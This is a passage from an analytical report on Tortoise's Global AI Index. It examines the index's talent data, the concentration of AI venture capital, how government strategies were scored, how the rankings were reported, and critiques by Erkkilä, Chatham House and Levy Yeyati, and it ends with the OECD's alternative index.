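The same report also compares how common AI skills are among a country's LinkedIn members with the worldwide average for the same occupations, which depends less on the number of users. India scored 3.09, or about three times the average, followed by the United States with 2.24, Germany with 1.70 and China with 1.56. China was fourth of the 15 countries listed, far better than its 24th place on Tortoise's talent measure. The LinkedIn comparison could overstate China's skills if the few Chinese workers who use the site are unusually skilled, but it suggests that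 low use of the site accounts for part of China's low rank on Tortoise's measure.

### Did Coursera data fix the problem?

Tortoise tried to fill these gaps with Coursera's enrolment data, but they were of limited help. Coursera is also an American website used unevenly around the world, and its data show who is studying AI rather than who can already build it. With these data included, India ranked second on talent and China 24th, so the correction may have helped India much more. Confirming this would require the scores both countries would have received without Coursera.

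Evidence from outside these websites puts China much higher. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that 28% of top AI researchers were working in China in 2022. But top researchers are a small part of the workforce, and data on the rest are scarce. CSET's review found "surprisingly little" on China's AI workforce, mostly occasional reports from ministries, universities, companies and the press.

The gap has not closed since. *Talent in, talent out*, a study of more than 1.6 million AI professionals by the European think tank interface, found the largest numbers in the United States and India but left out China's domestic workforce for lack of data. The Indian news site ThePrint cited figures from Stanford's 2026 report that also exclude China: 220,520 researchers in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany.

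The American lead in talent over every country except China is therefore well supported. VentureBeat's summary that China "falls behind when it comes to talent" is much less well supported, because the data cover China poorly.

### Concentration since 2021

American companies now take an even larger share of the money. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) puts venture capital investment in AI at $258.7 billion for 2025, or 61% of all venture capital, up from 30% in 2022. It also breaks the total down by where the companies are based.

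| Companies based in | Venture capital for AI in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion | 75% |
| European Union | $15.8 billion | 6% |
| China | $13.9 billion | 5% |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | 5% |
| All other countries | about $21 billion | 8% |

The OECD counts only venture capital, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with Tortoise's or Stanford HAI's. Still, its American share for 2025 is well above both of their estimates for 2021. American companies raised 14 times as much as Chinese ones in 2025, compared with about six times in Tortoise's 2021 data and three times in Stanford HAI's.

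The American share is smaller when measured by where the money comes from. Investors in the United States supplied $124 billion, or 56% of the AI venture capital that the OECD sorted by the investor's country. The totals also omit what large companies spend themselves. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report.

AI workers have not followed investment to the United States. Stanford HAI found that the country still had more AI talent than any other, but that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Some are also leaving. In interface's data, among American workers who changed jobs, the share who took one abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% by 2025.

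The United States received 83% of the world's venture capital in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase data cited in AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Should Worry Everyone*. This latest investment figure is higher again, but it covers all venture capital, not just AI.

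## How government strategies were scored and how the results were used

Most of the Global AI Index measures what companies, universities and programmers do. Government plans count mainly through one sub-pillar, government strategy, which had 4% of the weight in 2023. But having a strategy also helped a country get into the ranking. Governments were among Tortoise's intended readers too, since three had asked for the index.

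### What Tortoise scored

Cesareo and White describe the sub-pillar as a measure of a national government's commitment to AI, based on its spending commitments and national strategy. Erkkilä found that it drew heavily on national sources, whereas most global rankings take their data from international bodies. Someone at Tortoise probably had to read the strategies and score them, but it is unclear what earned a high score in 2021.

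Appointing a minister for AI could help a country qualify for the index, but the descriptions of the government strategy sub-pillar don't mention ministers. If having one earned points, it probably earned few. The United Arab Emirates has an AI minister, yet Al-Monitor reported that Saudi Arabia was the only country in the Middle East or North Africa to place higher than 23rd for government strategy in 2023.

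Ojeda-Castro and colleagues printed government strategy scores that very probably come from the late-2021 edition. Canada is first with 100 and China second with 95, followed by Saudi Arabia, Spain and France with scores between 91 and 92. The United States is 17th with 77, behind Colombia (85) and Slovenia (80). Switzerland, third in the world for research, scores 12, and South Africa is last with 0.

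Total spending can't have counted for much in these scores. In 2019 Tortoise found that governments had publicly earmarked more than $35 billion for AI over the next decade, including $22 billion from China. If Tortoise had scaled those totals from lowest to highest, China would have come first and most other countries would have scored close to zero. The content of the strategies, or spending relative to the size of the economy, must have mattered more.

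The amount a government promises is also a poor guide to what it achieves with the money. Chatham House objected that public investment figures can't account for differences in how countries spend the money.

### Secret spending

Tortoise could count only what governments made public. In her 2020 interview with Zicari, Mousavizadeh acknowledged that governments might have allocated "many more billions" secretly through defence departments. She later argued to Zicari that clandestine work is only a small part of the whole. Private investors put only $36 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2020, so the two claims are hard to reconcile unless the secret billions are spread over many years.

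When Zicari pointed out that China and the United States are secretive too, she replied that companies now outspend governments. Her example was Amazon, whose spending on research and infrastructure in 2019 was about ten times the $3.5 billion budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That comparison doesn't address Zicari's point about secrecy, since DARPA's budget is public and DARPA is only one agency.

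Even so, secret budgets could hardly have changed the ranking through the government strategy sub-pillar. Russia already scores 90 there, and a full 100 would add only 0.4 points to its weighted total. The larger risk is that Tortoise misses researchers and supercomputers in military programmes when it scores talent, research and infrastructure, which have far more weight.

### What four points can do

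Strategy scores range from 0 to 100 and have a weight of 4%, so they add at most four points to a country's total before rescaling and only slightly more afterwards.

Saudi Arabia came first for government strategy in 2023 but 31st overall. In 2024 it was first for strategy again and had risen to 14th overall, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024). Since it already had the top strategy score, its climb of 17 places must have come from other parts of the index or from changes in method.

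But four points can matter a lot when countries' scores are close. With the 2023 weights applied to the 2021 scores, Britain has 39.1 points and Israel has 38.5. Israel's strategy score is only 44, and a score of 61, about the same as Italy's, would have put it in third place, ahead of Britain. Switzerland would come 13th by the same calculation, or ninth if it had Canada's strategy score. The 2021 weights may have been different, but the example shows why a government might want to publish a strategy even if it cared only about its rank.

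A government strategy can count for more in other indexes. According to Chatham House, Oxford Insights gives equal weight to ten measures, one of which is whether a country has an AI strategy. A strategy would therefore be worth up to ten points out of 100.

### Which countries got in

National AI strategies were still fairly rare when Tortoise expanded the index. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) reports that Canada published the first in 2017 and that more than 30 other countries and regions had published one by December 2020. Tortoise ranked 62 countries that month, so many of them must have qualified with an unfinished strategy or in some other way, such as by setting up AI institutes.

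In late 2021 VentureBeat named eight countries that had officially released strategies since Tortoise's previous report: Slovenia, Turkey, Ireland, Egypt, Malaysia, Brazil, Vietnam and Chile. The inclusion of Slovenia, Vietnam and Chile was surprising, because Tortoise had added them in 2020 for having recently published a national approach to AI. The table combines the two lists with the strategy scores.

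| Country | Added to the index in 2020 | New strategy reported in late 2021 | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Yes | – | 85.3 |
| Slovenia | Yes | Yes | 80.4 |
| Ireland | – | Yes | 69.4 |
| Vietnam | Yes | Yes | 68.9 |
| Egypt | – | Yes | 68.7 |
| Brazil | – | Yes | 67.7 |
| Turkey | – | Yes | 67.5 |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | 60.5 |
| Malaysia | – | Yes | 47.6 |
| Slovakia | Yes | – | 43.1 |
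| Greece | Yes | – | 22.2 |
| Bahrain | Yes | – | 17.7 |
| Armenia | Yes | – | 14.4 |

Vietnam's strategy dates from 2021, according to a later Chatham House paper on national AI capabilities, so Tortoise admitted the country before the final document came out, probably on the basis of a draft or an announcement. The same explanation would fit Slovenia and Chile, but confirming it would require the publication dates of their strategies.

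Tortoise seems to have been much stricter in scoring strategies than in admitting countries. It admitted Armenia, Bahrain and Greece because each had a national approach to AI, but gave each less than a quarter of Canada's score for strategy. Ireland, Egypt, Brazil, Turkey and Malaysia were in the index from the start, before the strategies VentureBeat reported.

The 62 countries are therefore not representative of the world. Cesareo and White describe them as countries "that have chosen to invest" in AI. By contrast, Digital Watch reported that only 30% of the 160 countries in the 2021 Oxford Insights index, or about 48, had an AI strategy, and that another 9% were working on one.

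This matters for research that uses Tortoise's data to explain why some countries do better than others. Ojeda-Castro and colleagues estimated how strongly talent, infrastructure and the operating environment were linked to innovation across the 62 countries. Talent had the strongest link (0.644), followed by infrastructure (0.310), and they detected no link for the operating environment (−0.046). They advised governments to invest in education and infrastructure.

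These links may not hold in the countries that Tortoise left out. Tortoise also built the scores itself, partly from the same websites, so some of the correlation between talent and innovation may come from how the index is made. A correlation can't show that spending more on education would produce more innovation. The article's text also gives Vietnam's strategy score as 30.92, but its table lists that figure for Uruguay.

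### Dashboards for governments

With the 2020 edition, Tortoise launched national dashboards where officials could follow their country's results on all 143 indicators. Officials could also set a target, such as a number of AI graduates, and see the score and rank their country would have if it met the target. Mousavizadeh said the dashboards contained "implicit policy recommendations", because governments could see what would improve their rank.

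The calculations above for Israel and Switzerland are simple versions of this. They show how reaching a target would help a country's rank, but not whether a policy would reach it or whether doing so would benefit the country. Switzerland could gain 3.5 points either by matching Canada's strategy score or by raising its own talent score from 26 to 49. Writing a strategy is surely quicker than training or attracting that many specialists, so a government that followed the dashboard would be tempted to start with the strategy.

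Mousavizadeh didn't name any governments that used the dashboards, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

### How the results were reported

The Indian government's AI portal, INDIAai, published an article on the 2021 results that opened with the growth in worldwide investment. It named the top three countries but did not give India's rank. The article was mostly Tortoise's own material. One long sentence describing the index is almost identical to one in VentureBeat's report, and its phrase "ambition and muscle" also appears in JW Insights' account. All three outlets probably worked from the same press release.

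Copying can spread mistakes. VentureBeat and JW Insights both printed the impossible figure for Israel's funding per head. INDIAai and VentureBeat also described the index as a ranking of "AI preparedness", although Tortoise's own term was capacity. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) uses "preparedness" to mean a country's ability to adapt to AI, for example by retraining workers who lose their jobs. A reader who took the word in that sense would expect the index to cover adaptation, which it mostly leaves out.

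JW Insights led with China's second place and credited the country's infrastructure and government support. VentureBeat, an American site, led with investment. Reports on other editions often led with the home country's position. *Finland is going up in the Global AI Index*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, announced that Finland had reached 11th place. This must refer to the 2020 edition, since the article mentions 143 indicators. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st in government strategy in Tortoise’s Global AI Index* (2023) shows that the Saudi state news agency publicised the country's first place for government strategy that year.

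Raconteur, a British business publication, used the index to examine Britain's new national AI strategy. The country ranked fourth for talent and third for research, but 11th for development and 19th for infrastructure. These rankings are more useful than the overall rank because they show particular weaknesses that the strategy could address.

Chatham House criticised AI indexes in 2023 but later used Tortoise's 2024 ranks in its paper on national AI capabilities. The paper treats the United States and China as AI superpowers and lists 16 countries and the European Union as middle powers. The middle powers range from Singapore in third place to Vietnam in 58th, so the grouping can't have been based on those ranks.

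### Did a rank change any policy?

None of the official or press uses above is evidence that a country's rank changed its policy. A government can quote its rank in a speech without changing what it does. Showing that the rank changed a policy would require some evidence that the government acted because of it and would otherwise have done something else.

Chatham House wrote in 2023 that rising in the rankings had become "a matter of policy" for many states, but it named none of them in that passage. Vietnam's 2021 strategy comes close to an example. It aims to make the country one of the top four in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations for AI research and applications by 2030. However, that goal isn't tied to Tortoise's index, and a government could set one like it without consulting any index.

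Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, goes further, arguing that countries "invest for the index". In this view, governments publish glossy strategies, chase patents and set up showcase institutions because rankings reward them, and neglect less visible work such as putting AI to use. The paper's examples include the United Arab Emirates, which it says hired top talent to climb the innovation tables, and Singapore, which moved AI policy to the centre of government.

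The Israeli and Swiss calculations show that the incentive is real, but the examples of Singapore and the Emirates are weak evidence that governments responded to it. Singapore had many other reasons to reorganise its AI policy. The Emirates rose from 34th to 12th for research in Tortoise's 2024 edition, and from 39th to ninth for development, but hiring researchers would help to raise those rankings whether the aim was a better rank or better research.

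### Erkkilä's argument about competition

Rankings might also affect policy by shaping what governments think AI policy is about. Erkkilä argues that each ranking carries a "policy script", a diagnosis of a problem and a set of remedies. A low rank for talent, for example, implies that a country has a talent problem and should train or attract more specialists.

To find out where the scripts for AI came from, he compared three AI rankings with four older indexes of competitiveness, innovation and human capital. Much of the AI rankings' structure came from the older indexes. Tortoise's "pillars" resemble those of the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index, and its talent measures are based on the idea that countries compete for skilled workers. Visa rules count as part of a country's ability to attract talent.

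Erkkilä concludes that the rankings frame AI policy as a race for talent and data. Ethics and international regulation don't fit that frame easily, so they get little attention, even though the makers of the rankings describe AI as a revolution.

He treats Tortoise as a partial exception. Its index has far more AI-specific data than the others and includes data protection, public trust, gender diversity and participation in setting international standards. But the 2023 weights support his main point. The operating environment, which covers regulation and public opinion, has 6% of the weight, while talent, research and commercial ventures together have 65%.

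But his evidence concerns what the rankings contain, not what governments did after reading them. He himself notes that national strategies discuss ethics as well as competitiveness, which would be surprising if rankings had narrowed governments' ideas as much as he fears.

### Tortoise's defence and the promised section on regulation

Tortoise answered this kind of criticism by saying that it had chosen to measure only capacity and activity. Mousavizadeh said in 2020 that a separate index on AI ethics would follow that year. In April 2021 her team was still working on the subject, and the promised section on policy regulation was a month away.

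Later editions had no separate section on regulation. The 2023 index had the same seven sub-pillars as the first, and so did the 2024 edition, as Security Informed reported. Tortoise may have added some indicators on regulation to the operating environment sub-pillar, which Cesareo and White say covers the "regulatory context". The Portulans Institute lists the index among the few that cover governance as well as development. This seems to overstate its coverage of governance, since the operating environment has only 6% of the weight.

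It was still possible to measure responsible AI use in 2020, despite reasonable worry about the lack of agreement on ethics. That year Oxford Insights tested a ranking of 34 countries based on principles from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, but found that data were hard to find. According to Erkkilä, the United States and Britain did poorly in the test, though both were near the top of Oxford Insights' main index.

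Levy Yeyati's comparison of seven indexes also suggests that including ethics could change a ranking considerably, depending on its weight. Tortoise's scores correlate closely with Stanford's (0.88), but scores from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assesses human rights and government commitments, correlate negatively with Stanford's (−0.44).

Measuring only capacity is fair as long as readers know that a high rank doesn't mean a country's AI policy is good overall. Tortoise didn't always make this clear. Mousavizadeh said in 2021 that AI could benefit countries mutually, but when Tortoise released the 2024 edition, its editor Alexi Mostrous said it showed "who's winning in AI, who's losing, and why".

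Chatham House warned that the idea of a race could lead governments to sidestep ethical principles if they think gaining an advantage in some area is urgent enough. It suggested that a country's ability to use AI well might depend more on the rule of law, a free press, economic equality and education outside the sciences.

### An official alternative

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published the technical paper for its OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026 (OECD, 2026). Like Tortoise's, it is a composite index. It combines data the OECD already collected with new measures, and tracks both national AI capabilities and how far governments have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI.

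That gives the OECD a standard for judging policy, which Tortoise said it did not have itself. The OECD explained its plan for the index by saying that policymakers needed to assess whether AI was trustworthy and benefited people and the planet, as well as how innovative it was. The plan included measures of trust and environmental impact, consultation with statistical bodies and a method endorsed by governments.

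Government endorsement may make officials more willing to rely on the results. It also gives governments a say in how they are judged, and they may resist measures that make them look bad. Tortoise could choose its indicators without governments' approval, although it relied on their published promises when scoring their strategies.
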